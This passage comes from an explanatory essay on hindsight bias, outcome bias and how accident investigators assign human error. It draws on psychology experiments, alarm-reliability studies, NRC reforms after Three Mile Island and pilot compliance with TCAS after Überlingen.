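Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. According to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalog of replications, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an average *d* of 0.60, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, registered their plan in advance, ran the same experiment with 431 Brazilians, and found no difference between the groups. When they pooled all their comparisons, *d* was only 0.12. The catalog lists a second failure, by Pinto (2024), but the result it quotes is almost word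 for word the same as Seda's, so the two probably describe the same data. Chen and colleagues also repeated a related experiment, on judgments about the future, with 608 people, and FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives an average *d* of 0.40 for it.

Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that later studies found hindsight bias in many experimental and real settings. He is obviously attached to the idea, but the evidence no longer depends on one set of stories about Gurkas. He also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked beforehand might help. For investigators, a minute-by-minute account of what the operators could see, which supporters of the new view recommend, is therefore a better precaution than a reminder to be fair.

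Having several authors may not be enough to prevent hindsight bias either. Meuer (2022) notes that earlier research had found it in Wikipedia articles, which many people write and correct together.

### Judging a decision by its result

A judge could estimate the risks perfectly and still be unfair to someone who took a sensible risk and was unlucky. To test for this, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told their participants the risks, so that hindsight could not distort their estimates. Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions from −3, for incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, for clearly correct. In one case, a man of 55 had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate.

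The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success. This difference probably understates the effect of the outcome, because each student rated both versions of every case, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered study, removed that problem by showing each of 692 online participants only one version of the bypass story. The effect size *d* was between 0.77 and 1.10. At the lower figure, a random person who read about a success would rate the decision higher than one who read about a failure about 71% of the time. Even among participants who said that outcomes should not count, *d* was 0.64, although that estimate is imprecise. The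 evidence for outcome bias in this experiment is much stronger than the evidence for hindsight bias in Fischhoff's.

The outcome also changed people's views on whether most others would have made the same decision. This is a problem for both defenders and critics of operators, because both ask what other competent people would have done. Someone who only imagines the answer may base it on the outcome, so an investigator needs evidence from actual crews or a simulator.

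The severity of an outcome also influences experts' judgments. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to judge 21 real cases in which anesthesia had harmed a patient. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Every reviewer saw a mixture of original and altered cases. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent reduced the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change increased it by 28. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

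According to APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, a newsletter report from an anesthesia safety foundation, the researchers had been studying malpractice claims since 1985 and relied on such reviewers to estimate how much substandard care contributed to injuries. If reviewers judge care more harshly when the patient fares worse, these estimates partly measure the severity of the injuries.

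Courts face a similar problem. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave participants the facts about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. Some decided in advance, as if at an administrative hearing, whether the city should take it, and three quarters of them thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. Others learned that the city had not taken the precaution and a flood had followed, and most found the city negligent. Warning another group about hindsight made no significant difference.

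Participants in such experiments spend minutes on a case (Fischhoff's students took 20 to 30 minutes over a questionnaire), while the NRC's inspectors spent months on Three Mile Island. The longer work could correct a first impression or just add arguments for it, and none of these experiments shows which is more common.

### When an outcome is evidence

Thinking worse of a decision because it ended badly can be reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge often lacks information that the decision maker had, and that a bad outcome is then a reasonable clue to that information. In an invented example, a fuel depot uses 100 drivers, ten of them careless. Each year, 5% of the careless drivers and 1% of the careful ones spill fuel.

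- The ten careless drivers cause 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 spills a year on average.
- The 90 careful drivers cause 90 × 0.01 = 0.9.
- Careless drivers therefore account for 0.5 of every 1.4 spills, or about 36%.

A manager who knows only that a driver has spilled fuel should raise her estimate of the chance that he is careless from 10% to 36%. That is a good reason to investigate him, but he is still more likely to be careful than careless. If she then learns that he checked the sight glass and followed the manual exactly, the spill is no further evidence about his care. An outcome is useful evidence at the start of an inquiry, but it should count for less as investigators learn more about what the person knew and did.

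This may also explain some of what the anesthesiologists did. A reviewer who reads about a permanent injury might suspect that the care was worse than the summary suggests. Baron and Hershey's students had less reason to consider the outcome, because they knew the odds and had instructions to judge only the quality of the thinking.

Outcomes can also teach people about risks. Fischhoff accepted this in 1975, giving the example of a judge who has seen the Gurkas win two of four identical campaigns. If they win the fifth campaign, he should raise his estimate of their chances above 50%. Some of the apparent bias may be a by-product of such learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a replication study, describes an experiment by Groß and colleagues (2023) in which hindsight bias went together with better estimates of things the participants had not yet judged.

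Engineers learned from the Three Mile Island accident that a stuck relief valve was more dangerous than they had supposed. The people on shift cannot be faulted for not knowing this beforehand.

Outcome bias doesn't explain every verdict on the operators. The crew at Davis-Besse cut off the same pumps with no serious result, and the NRC's regional office still wanted the utility to call it an operator error. The office seems to have based that view on the action itself. The outcome had more effect on how much people cared, since Davis-Besse made no headlines.

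### Where an inquiry stops

An investigator who works backward from an accident can always look for an earlier cause. At Three Mile Island, an investigator can go from the operators to their gauge and training, then to the supplier's managers and the regulator, without reaching a natural stopping point.

Jens Rasmussen, the Danish engineer, argued that investigators stop tracing causes for practical reasons: they run out of information, they reach something familiar enough to be a satisfying explanation, or they find a cause that somebody knows how to fix. He also suggested why they so often stop at an operator. Tracing a mechanical failure back to a crack and then to a faulty weld is fairly easy, but continuing "through" a person is much harder, because that means explaining why the person thought as they did.

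All three of these reasons have influenced the inquiries into override disasters. At Staines the evidence ran out because the aircraft had no voice recorder. "Operator error" is a familiar explanation with a familiar cure, retraining. In 1986 the advisers who wrote the first international report on Chernobyl accepted an explanation because it seemed plausible. Stopping for a practical reason is not necessarily wrong, since an agency whose job is to prevent accidents has good reason to concentrate on what somebody can change. But readers may mistake the point where the inquiry stopped for the origin of the accident.

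The manual investigators use can determine in advance where they stop looking for causes. In 2009 Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel examined eight investigation manuals and found that each was based on an assumed model of how accidents happen. The models were all of one broad type, in which several chains of cause and effect combine. The three researchers concluded that "what you look for is what you find", and added that organizations then fix what they find. They studied only the manuals' instructions, and investigators may depart from a manual when a case doesn't fit it. The instructions generally did cover technology and organization as well as people, which counts against a simple version of the critics' complaint.

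Observers can disagree even about whether an error has occurred. Hollnagel and René Amalberti tested a method for counting errors by having psychologists and air traffic controllers watch the same controllers at work. Dekker reports in *Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners* that both groups had the same training in the method, yet very few errors appeared on both lists. The psychologists tended to attribute errors to lapses of attention or memory, while the observing controllers tended to attribute them to equipment, staffing and lack of time. The controllers who had been watched then said that some of the "errors" were deliberate responses to problems the observers had not noticed.

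The experiment shows that this way of counting was unreliable, and that a person's profession influences which causes he sees. Dekker concludes further that there is nothing inherently true about an error, and that a community of specialists creates it by agreeing on words and tools. That goes too far, because a person can still be wrong about an altitude. Dekker also reports that airline crews failed to notice more than half of the errors that cockpit observers recorded, and calls it "hubris" to treat this as a point in the observers' favor. But a crew that doesn't notice it has entered the wrong altitude has still entered it, and is in more danger for not noticing.

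Disagreement is also less severe after a major accident than during a normal shift. The Three Mile Island inquiries that Congress's auditors compared differed mostly in how far back they traced the causes, which was Rasmussen's point.

### Counting human error

People often try to settle the argument with a percentage. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, write that human failure is widely held responsible for 50% to 90% of accidents, depending on the industry. They also cite the best-known figure of this kind, from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which attributes 94% of road crashes to driver error.

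NHTSA's figure comes from a survey of about 5,500 crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators gave each crash one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash unavoidable and often the last failure in the sequence. They assigned it to the driver in about 94% of cases, and to the vehicle and the surroundings in about 2% each. The agency stated that the critical reason was not intended as the cause of the crash or as an assignment of fault, but many people who repeat the figure leave this out.

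A driver might fail to stop at a junction because a hedge hides the sign, a problem the town has known about for a year. He sees the other car too late, so the critical reason is recorded as his failure to recognize a hazard, and the crash is counted in the 94% attributed to drivers. Trimming the hedge would also have prevented it. If every crash in a survey were like this one, drivers would account for 100% of the critical reasons and the town could have prevented 100% of the crashes. Both figures can be true because most accidents have several necessary causes, and a table with one cause per accident leaves out the others.

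A count that attributes each accident to the last failure will nearly always attribute it to the driver or pilot, whatever the state of the road or aircraft. Drivers and pilots are there at the end, while designers and managers do their work months or years earlier.

Charles Perrow used a similar percentage to argue the opposite. According to a lecture slide about his book on the website of USENIX, a computing association, operators get the blame in 60 to 80% of cases, although they have to work with missing or wrong information. Perrow took the figure to show how often investigators blame operators, while someone who trusts the verdicts would take it to show how often operators fail. Both readings fit the data because the tables count verdicts, so nobody can use the percentage to prove the verdicts right or wrong.

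Some of the higher figures, including the British safety regulator's, also count the errors of designers and managers. With a definition that broad, it is surprising that the figures aren't closer to 100%.

Rates of operator-caused accidents also leave out the accidents that operators prevented. Dekker illustrates this problem with a deliberately ridiculous comparison. The United States had about 700,000 physicians, and an official estimate put deaths from medical error at between 44,000 and 98,000 a year. It had 80 million gun owners, who caused about 1,500 accidental deaths. That is 0.06 to 0.14 deaths per doctor and 0.000019 per gun owner, which would make doctors about 3,400 to 7,500 times as dangerous. The comparison ignores the many sick people who would die without a doctor's treatment.

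Xiao and colleagues seem uneasy about the figures they quote, and soon warn that the label "human error" is biased and tends to hide the underlying causes of accidents. The percentages support, at best, the claim that most accidents would not have happened without somebody's action, which few critics of operator-error verdicts have denied.

### Managers in hindsight

The psychological experiments don't show a bias against operators in particular. The defendant in Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment was a city, and the decision makers in Baron and Hershey's were mostly physicians. In *Hindsight bias*, a note on the origins of his research, Fischhoff credits a book on the attack on Pearl Harbor. It described how people afterward blamed two leaders far from the sharp end, Admiral Kimmel, the naval commander, and President Roosevelt, for missing signals buried in noise.

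Scientists can be targets too. Bernstein (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward*, describes a group of Italian earthquake experts and a former official who gave their assessment six days before an earthquake killed about 300 people in L'Aquila. In 2012 a court sentenced them to six years in prison for manslaughter. Bernstein sees this as a probable case of hindsight bias, but it is less straightforward than he suggests. The trial judge said he convicted them for a superficial assessment that falsely reassured the public, not for failing to predict the earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and cut the official's sentence to two years.

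Critics of operator-error verdicts should worry about this, because much of their case consists of warnings that managers ignored. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which draws lessons for artificial intelligence from past disasters, argues that people misunderstand such events as freak accidents. It says the hazards "were well-known beforehand" but social, political and economic factors kept anyone from acting on them. That may be true of the disasters it names, which include Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. But Fischhoff's experiments suggest that people would say the same about any disaster, whether or not it was true.

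James Reason's scheme did more than any other to turn investigators' attention to the blunt end, but he came to think that they might be searching too widely for causes. He objected that causes far away in time and place have little specific connection with the accident. Many, such as a country's economic policy, are outside the control of anyone who runs the plant. They also exist in a great many organizations that have no accident, a problem that Perrow had noticed too.

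Reason's warning weakens some charges against organizations much more than others. "Pressure to produce" exists nearly everywhere, so it explains little by itself. The misleading valve light at Three Mile Island was specific to one control panel, and its owner could have changed it. The unanswered letter about the emergency pumps falls between these two, because such letters are common but this one concerned a mistake that a crew had already made once on the same type of reactor. The further a cause is from the accident, the more an investigator needs to show that it made a difference. Investigators also need to show this for the operators' last action.

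### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest human. Three Mile Island was one of her examples.

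The idea contains two claims. The first, which experiments can test, is that people tend to blame whoever was at the controls. The second is that they blame that person more than his control over events justifies. To test the second claim, a study has to vary, or at least measure, how much control the person had.

Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) came close to testing both claims. They asked people to divide the blame in cases where a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made errors, they blamed the machine less. This is good support for Elish in cases of shared control, which include most overrides. Three Mile Island involved errors on both sides, since the indicator light was misleading and the operators misread the plant.

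Workers may even hold themselves responsible when a machine is in control. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at a Japanese fire station to imagine an ambulance that drove itself, so that nobody on board needed to touch the wheel or pedals. If it crashed on an ordinary journey, 21 (61.8%) would hold the crew most responsible, eight the manufacturer or its driving system, and five the fire department. For emergency runs, 19 still chose the crew. Most of those who chose the crew for both kinds of journey gave it well over half of the responsibility, about 85% on average.

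This was a small survey at a single station, and it did not ask about an ordinary ambulance with a human driver, so it can't show how much difference automation made. The respondents may also have assumed that a professional crew has a duty to supervise the vehicle. If so, they expected the crew to take control and were not blaming people who had none. One respondent said they would not use automated driving at all if the driver could be held responsible for a crash.

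Other experiments found that blame moves away from the human as automation increases. According to Yamazoe and Yamaguchi's summary of earlier work, Zhai and colleagues found that people held humans less responsible at higher levels of automation, partly because they thought the humans had less control. Li and colleagues found that people held manufacturers and the government more responsible when a self-driving car caused a crash than when a human driver did. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) describes an experiment by Furlough and colleagues in which participants blamed a robot hardly more than the surroundings when the researchers presented it as non-autonomous, but almost as much as the human when they presented it as autonomous.

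These results show that people do not always blame the nearest human. They take control into account, but perhaps not fully. Some studies in the same summary found that people assigned responsibility even to occupants who could not steer, in part because they thought the occupants should have foreseen the danger of getting in. People who already know about the crash are badly placed to judge what the occupants should have foreseen.

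The aftermath of the override disasters only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. The NRC examined what the operators had done at Three Mile Island but fined the company. After the collision at Überlingen, a Swiss court convicted managers at the air traffic company. Those convictions are limited evidence against Elish's idea, because the court could not have convicted the Tupolev's pilots or the Zurich controller, who had died before the trial.

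## What happens when the design changes

Critics of operator-error verdicts make a testable prediction that errors caused mainly by a misleading gauge, an untrustworthy alarm or a confusing rule should become rarer once someone corrects the fault. Suppose drivers at a fuel depot wrongly override the overfill protection ten times in a year. The depot then replaces its stained sight glasses and changes nothing else, and the next year the same drivers do it twice. Most of the first year's errors probably depended on the stained glasses.

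Evidence like this is more useful for establishing cause than for assigning blame. Clean glass also helps a driver who barely glances at it, so a fall in errors doesn't prove that everyone had been taking care. Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead, because companies tend to redesign after a bad year, when the next year would usually have been better anyway, and they tend to change equipment, training and rules together. Experimenters can change one thing at a time, but their participants rarely have much to lose.

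### How many alarms are true

An operator who hears an alarm needs to know how likely it is that the danger is real. This depends on how often danger is present when the device checks for it (*p*), the share of real dangers that set off the alarm (*d*), and the share of safe checks that set it off anyway (*f*):

P(danger | alarm) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The top of the fraction is the rate of true alarms and the bottom is the rate of all alarms. Suppose that danger is present in one check in 1,000, that the device detects 99.9% of dangers, and that it gives a false alarm in 1% of safe checks. In a million checks:

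- 1,000 checks involve danger, and the alarm sounds in 999 of them.
- 999,000 checks are safe, and the alarm sounds in 9,990 of them.
- Of the 10,989 alarms, 999 are true, or about 9%.

The device gives ten false alarms for every true one, even though it seems excellent, because safe moments are far more common than dangerous ones. If engineers cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01%, the device gives only about 100 false alarms in a million checks, and about 91% of all its alarms are true. Better detection would hardly help, because even if the original device caught every danger, only about 9% of its alarms would be true.

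Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that often only a small proportion of a detector's warnings are true, even when the detector is very sensitive and its designers have set a very strict threshold.

Operators can still be right to obey an alarm that is usually false. With ten false alarms for each true one, obeying all of them is worthwhile if a missed danger does more than ten times as much harm as a needless stop, and in an airliner or a nuclear plant it usually does far more. But that is hard to remember after a run of false alarms. At this rate, a new crew's first ten alarms have a 39% chance of all being false. The crew would then be correct to conclude that the alarm is unreliable, but that would not make it safe to ignore the eleventh.

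### What people do with unreliable alarms

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had 138 students do a demanding task while alarms sounded. Either 25, 50 or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

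Matching responses to reliability is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true and he responds to a random quarter of all alarms, he misses three quarters of the real dangers. He is also right only 62.5% of the time, against 75% if he ignored every alarm, so matching is the worse strategy even if a needless response is as bad as a missed danger. If a missed danger is much worse, he should respond to every alarm. The experiment supports the critics on one point, since the quality of the alarm changed most people's behavior predictably. But the students also misjudged how to respond to a bad alarm, and a better alarm would only have made that misjudgment less harmful.

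False alarms and missed dangers affect people differently. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target centered while watching a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. In half of the 80 trials the gauge went outside its permitted range, and the students had to press a key. One of the four groups had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. The other two had alarms that were wrong in 32 of the 80 trials. One alarm's errors were all false alarms, and the other's were all missed failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

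| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond to a failure when the alarm was right | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Share of true alarms that students accepted | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Share of the alarm's errors that students accepted | – | – | 35% | 5% |
| Skill at telling failures from normal readings (*d′*, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

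The alarm that gave false warnings was worse than no alarm, because it made the students slower and less accurate at the job it was meant to help with. They also did badly at the joystick task, even when the alarm was silent. This alarm never missed a failure, so they had no need to watch the gauge while it was silent, but they seem to have watched it anyway. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people may come to distrust the whole device.

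These students still accepted 93% of the true alarms, apparently after checking the gauge first. Only 40 of their 72 alarms (56%) were true, so if they had matched their response rate to that share, as in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues, they would have responded to only a little over half of the alarms. Being able to check may explain much of the difference between the two experiments. If so, a designer who cannot eliminate false alarms should at least make alarms quick to verify. An extra second spent checking could matter a great deal to a pilot close to the ground, though it would have mattered little in the control room at Three Mile Island.

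Both experiments used students, and those in the second faced a failure in every other trial, whereas a real operator may wait years for one. No participant had to decide whether to switch off a safety system. The results make it more plausible that the stall protection's reputation for false alarms affected the Trident crew at Staines, who disabled it, but they are not evidence of what the crew believed.

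### Nuclear crews and hidden faults

Tests with professional operators resemble the disasters more closely. Between October and December 2006, 14 crews took part in an experiment in a simulated nuclear control room at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Each crew had three licensed operators from pressurized water reactors, the type used at Three Mile Island. They dealt with two emergencies. In one, a steam generator tube broke, which lets radioactive water leak out of the cooling circuit. In the other, the plant lost all its feedwater.

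Every crew faced an easier and a harder version of each emergency. The easier version was a regularly practiced emergency with no other fault. The harder version added further malfunctions so the researchers could see what happens when one fault masks the signs of another. Because the same crews did both versions, differences in skill between crews could not explain a difference in results.

The purpose was to check methods of human reliability analysis, which engineers use to estimate the chance that a crew will fail at a task. In *International HRA Empirical Study*, Bye, Lois and colleagues compared the methods' predictions with what the crews did after the broken tube. The NRC later published the overall lessons. The analysts had assumed that crews would follow their written procedures. This was roughly true in the easier versions, but in the harder ones the analysts' predictions went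 wrong because the crews did not always follow the procedures strictly and often relied on their own knowledge to diagnose the problem.

The same licensed operators therefore behaved differently when the evidence from the plant was more confusing. This supports the critics and counts against treating every departure from procedure as a sign of a bad crew. But the harder versions contained more faults as well as more misleading evidence, so a crew might have struggled with them even if every instrument had been clear. The crews might also have had unusual habits, and researchers debated whether their looser use of procedures was peculiar to their plants or their country.

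If half the crews in such a test find the fault in time and the other half don't, the display can't fully explain the failures, because every crew used the same one. A fair verdict on a real crew needs both the average failure rate, which shows how hard the situation was, and the variation between crews, which shows how much depended on the people.

### Levers that pilots could tell apart

The oldest field evidence comes from American military aircraft. During the Second World War the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis worked on controls that pilots could tell apart by touch. The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022) reports that aircraft still have such controls. In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones studied 460 errors that pilots had made in operating controls.

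Dekker writes in *The New View of Human Error* that a large part of these were confusions between the flap and landing gear handles. A typical pilot landed, meant to raise the flaps, and raised the wheels instead. "A large part" may be a little strong, since one contemporary count put this confusion at about one error in eight. The biggest group, about a fifth, involved four handles that controlled engine power. Pilots had to move them in a fixed order to increase power and in the reverse order to reduce it, but few aircraft had the handles arranged in that order.

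This clustering is the strongest part of the evidence. Careless pilots can make many different mistakes, so if carelessness were the only cause, the errors would probably be scattered.

The evidence that the new controls fixed the problem is weaker. Fitts and Jones collected their cases through interviews and written reports. They used the same method for a companion report, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), which analyzed 270 instrument-reading errors that pilots had been asked to describe in detail. This method is good for finding out what kinds of errors people make, but it can't show how often they make them. Nobody knew how many times pilots had used the same handles correctly, and pilots who died could not describe their mistakes. There is also no matching count from after the redesign to compare with the 460 cases. Wartime training and flying ended in the same period,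 so errors would probably have fallen somewhat even with the old handles.

Still, the redesign probably made some difference. A pilot can feel the shape of a handle without looking down, so he benefits without having to be more careful. But shape protects only against slips. At Three Mile Island, Frederick reached for the control he meant to use, so a better-shaped one would not have helped him.

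### New instruments in American control rooms

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required changes to give operators better information about the plant's condition. It told companies to install a reliable indicator of whether relief and safety valves were open, using either a sensor on the valve or a measurement of flow in its discharge pipe. It also required a monitor for the boiling margin, which is how many degrees the water is below its boiling point. At Three Mile Island, this monitor would have read about zero while the pressurizer gauge made the plant appear to have too much water.

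In NUREG-0737, its main list of requirements after the accident, the NRC asked for more. Companies had to give operators an "unambiguous, easy-to-interpret indication" that the core was not getting enough cooling, and the NRC set out what that meant:

- The instruments had to work both when the pumps were circulating water full of steam and when still water was boiling away. The Three Mile Island crew had faced each of these in turn.
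- They must not give a false indication because of something unrelated.
- They had to warn operators before cooling became inadequate, and keep working until the core was completely uncovered. Temperature readings at the top of the core had to go up to at least 1,800°F.
- Companies had to analyze how operators would use each display and alarm, taking into account which other alarms would be sounding and which ones deserved priority.

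Plants also had to have a gauge for water on the floor of the containment building, with a range from the bottom of the building to the level that 600,000 gallons would reach. The NRC's *Task I.D* describes a further proposal to study whether more plants needed a display of safety systems that were bypassed or could not work. The NRC thought such a display could help eliminate errors such as leaving valves in the wrong position, which blocked the emergency feedwater lines at Three Mile Island.

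The NRC had wanted the extra instruments for core cooling by January 1981 but postponed the deadline by a year because manufacturers were still developing ways to measure the water level in a reactor. It also insisted on reviewing each new system before operators used it to make decisions. This was sensible given the PORV light, which the company had added to help its operators.

Emergency procedures also changed. The new symptom-based procedures start from what the crew can see, such as a shrinking margin to boiling, and give actions that make sense whatever the cause. Operators can therefore respond without the early diagnosis that the Three Mile Island crew failed to make.

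No American nuclear power plant has had a core melt since the 1979 accident. The country's reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years before it and have run for more than 4,000 since. If the risk had stayed at one in 400 per reactor-year, the chance of getting through 4,000 without a melt would have been (1 − 1/400)⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000. So the risk either fell or was never that high.

A single accident isn't enough to tell with confidence whether the risk fell or stayed the same. If the true risk had always been one in 2,000 per reactor-year, there would have been about an 18% chance of at least one melt in the first 400 reactor-years and a 14% chance of none in the next 4,000. The chance of both is only 2 or 3%, so some improvement is the better explanation.

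It is much harder to say which change produced this result. In the same few years, companies improved their simulators and put an engineer on each shift to advise the operators, and the industry set up an institute to inspect plants and share lessons between them. The critics favored most of these changes, so the record supports their general position, but it cannot show that a better valve indicator would have prevented the accident. The Beznau crew had an accurate indicator and found their stuck valve in three minutes. That is still more direct evidence about the indicator, though it is only one case.

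### Limits on stopping the pumps

New instruments left operators free to decide what to do. Another of the reforms took away some of that freedom. On April 5, 1979, eight days after the accident, the NRC told plants with B&W reactors to leave HPI running once it had started, until one of two conditions held:

1. Both low-pressure pumps were each delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute, and conditions had been stable for 20 minutes.
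2. HPI had been running for 20 minutes, and the water entering and leaving the reactor was at least 50°F below its boiling point.

If the margin later fell below 50°F, operators had to start HPI again. They were also to stop relying on the pressurizer level alone.

This rule closely matches the one Bert Dunn at B&W settled on in February 1978, including the 50 degrees. Its main addition was the 20 minutes of running time. B&W had left the question unresolved for thirteen months, and the regulator resolved it about a week after a core melted. The instruction to restart HPI was also valuable, because the crews at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island had left it off or low after closing the leaking valve.

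But leaving emergency pumps on can also do harm. The NRC's *IE Circular No. 78-05, Inadvertent Safety Injection During Cooldown* (1978) describes an event on January 23, 1978 at Salem, a plant with a Westinghouse reactor. Operators were cooling the reactor down when the emergency pumps started by mistake. The pumps forced 61°F water into a cooling circuit at 403°F, and the sudden cold stressed the nozzles where the water entered. The operators stopped the injection after two to four and a half minutes.

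The Salem operators were right to override the system. At the pressure in their circuit, water boils at almost 600°F, so theirs was nearly 200 degrees below its boiling point. There was also no leak for the pumps to make up for. A rule based only on the boiling margin would have let the operators stop the pumps immediately. The 20-minute minimum would have kept the cold water flowing four to ten times as long as it actually did.

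The NRC soon made some allowance for this. Its *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979), issued on April 14, repeated the rule but added that concern for the reactor vessel should limit how long HPI ran and how far the water cooled. (Cold makes steel more brittle, and high pressure in a cold vessel might crack it.) Operators again had to balance two dangers, though now with a clear minimum margin. The details were still unsettled in October, when NRC staff met the three suppliers of pressurized water reactors and groups of plant owners to discuss when operators could stop HPI, according to the NRC's *Summary of Meeting Held on October 12, 1979* (1979).

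A restriction is also weaker evidence for the critics than a new instrument, even if both prevent the same accident. Suppose that a plant installs a boiling-margin monitor, leaves the rules unchanged, and finds that crews no longer cut off HPI too soon. That would suggest that the earlier crews lacked information. A lock on the switch would stop the errors whether the earlier crews were misled, badly trained or lazy, so its success would fit both the view that operators are unreliable and the view that the gauge was at fault.

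The NRC introduced the rule and the monitor close together, so their effects can't be separated using the record. An operator can't obey a rule about the boiling margin without knowing what the margin is, and a monitor is more useful to someone who knows how large the margin should be. So the best version of the rule was partly a way of teaching operators what to look at. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island thought the industry had failed to recognize operators and managers as "an important safety system", and a complete ban on overrides would have given up some of that protection.

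### Collision warnings since Überlingen

The main rule change after the Überlingen collision was also a restriction. Pilots must now follow a climb or descend instruction from the collision-avoidance system, TCAS, even if a controller has told them to do something else. *Resolution advisories* (2025), published by the Swiss aviation regulator BAZL, says they must do so immediately. It gives the example of an airliner on approach that received an instruction to climb because a small aircraft was performing aerobatics beneath it. A crew in that position may not know why they have to climb, so a rule that let them wait until they were convinced would be of little use.

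Pilots often don't respond correctly to TCAS instructions. The most recent Europe-wide study, Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There*, used radar recordings covering nine million flight hours. It found that pilots followed only 38% of instructions. In 58% of cases, they failed to follow the instruction or flew in the opposite direction. The international controllers' federation, IFATCA, reports that pilots flew in the opposite direction in 34% of cases, which leaves 24% in which they did not follow the instruction.

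The figures are not very new. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) published the full report in February 2022, but in September 2020 *TCAS pilot compliance assessment based on radar data* (Drozdowski, 2020) had already presented results from the same year of flying.

Timing explains part of the poor result. The 38% refers to the first seconds after an instruction. By 12 seconds, the share of pilots following it had improved markedly, though almost a third were still not flying it correctly. Many pilots therefore responded late rather than refusing. Lateness matters because TCAS allows a pilot only five seconds to begin the maneuver, but it differs from the failing at Überlingen, where the commander considered the instruction and rejected it.

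*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* did not look into the reasons, but lack of practice may be one. The study covered 1,184 instructions, or about one for every 7,600 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one about every eleven years. Some of the aircraft that flew the wrong way may also have been climbing or descending already, as the Tupolev was. Both explanations are speculation, because radar records what an aircraft did and not what its crew was thinking.

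The study cannot show whether the new rule works, because nobody has reported how many of the 1,184 cases involved the situation the rule is meant for, in which a crew hear one thing from TCAS and another from a controller. There is also no comparable figure from before 2002. IFATCA says that the results are in line with earlier studies and calls the trend alarming, which does not suggest a great improvement. Engineers have also changed TCAS since the accident. A later version is better at reversing its instructions when one crew disobeys, so a fall in collisions would not show that pilots had become more obedient.

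The danger from poor compliance is also uncertain. FlightGlobal reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization behind the study, described the study as "not well placed" to determine whether safety had suffered. The study found some cases in which two aircraft came much closer vertically because a pilot had not responded correctly, but too few for a statistical conclusion.

These numbers are evidence against the idea that contradictory manuals were the whole problem at Überlingen, since pilots with a much clearer rule still often get the maneuver wrong. But they also make it harder to treat the Tupolev's crew as unusually bad pilots. When more than half of professional crews fail to perform the maneuver correctly in the first seconds, replacing a few individuals will not help much. Better simulator training is the obvious thing to try, and IFATCA recommends focusing it on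 the situations in which crews have responded incorrectly.

Airlines may soon have better evidence than radar provides. In January 2022, IATA, the airlines' trade association, produced guidance with Eurocontrol on measuring compliance from data recorded in flight. IATA planned to give participating airlines these measures from 2025. An airline that changed its training could then compare its own crews before and after, perhaps with no other changes that year to confuse the comparison.

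Compliance figures leave out crews who never receive an instruction. The Eurocontrol study found about 50 aircraft a day flying in European airspace with TCAS in a mode that announces nearby traffic but does not tell the pilot to climb or descend, and others with TCAS out of service. The rule on obeying TCAS does not protect the people in those aircraft.

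## What these disasters say about human judgment

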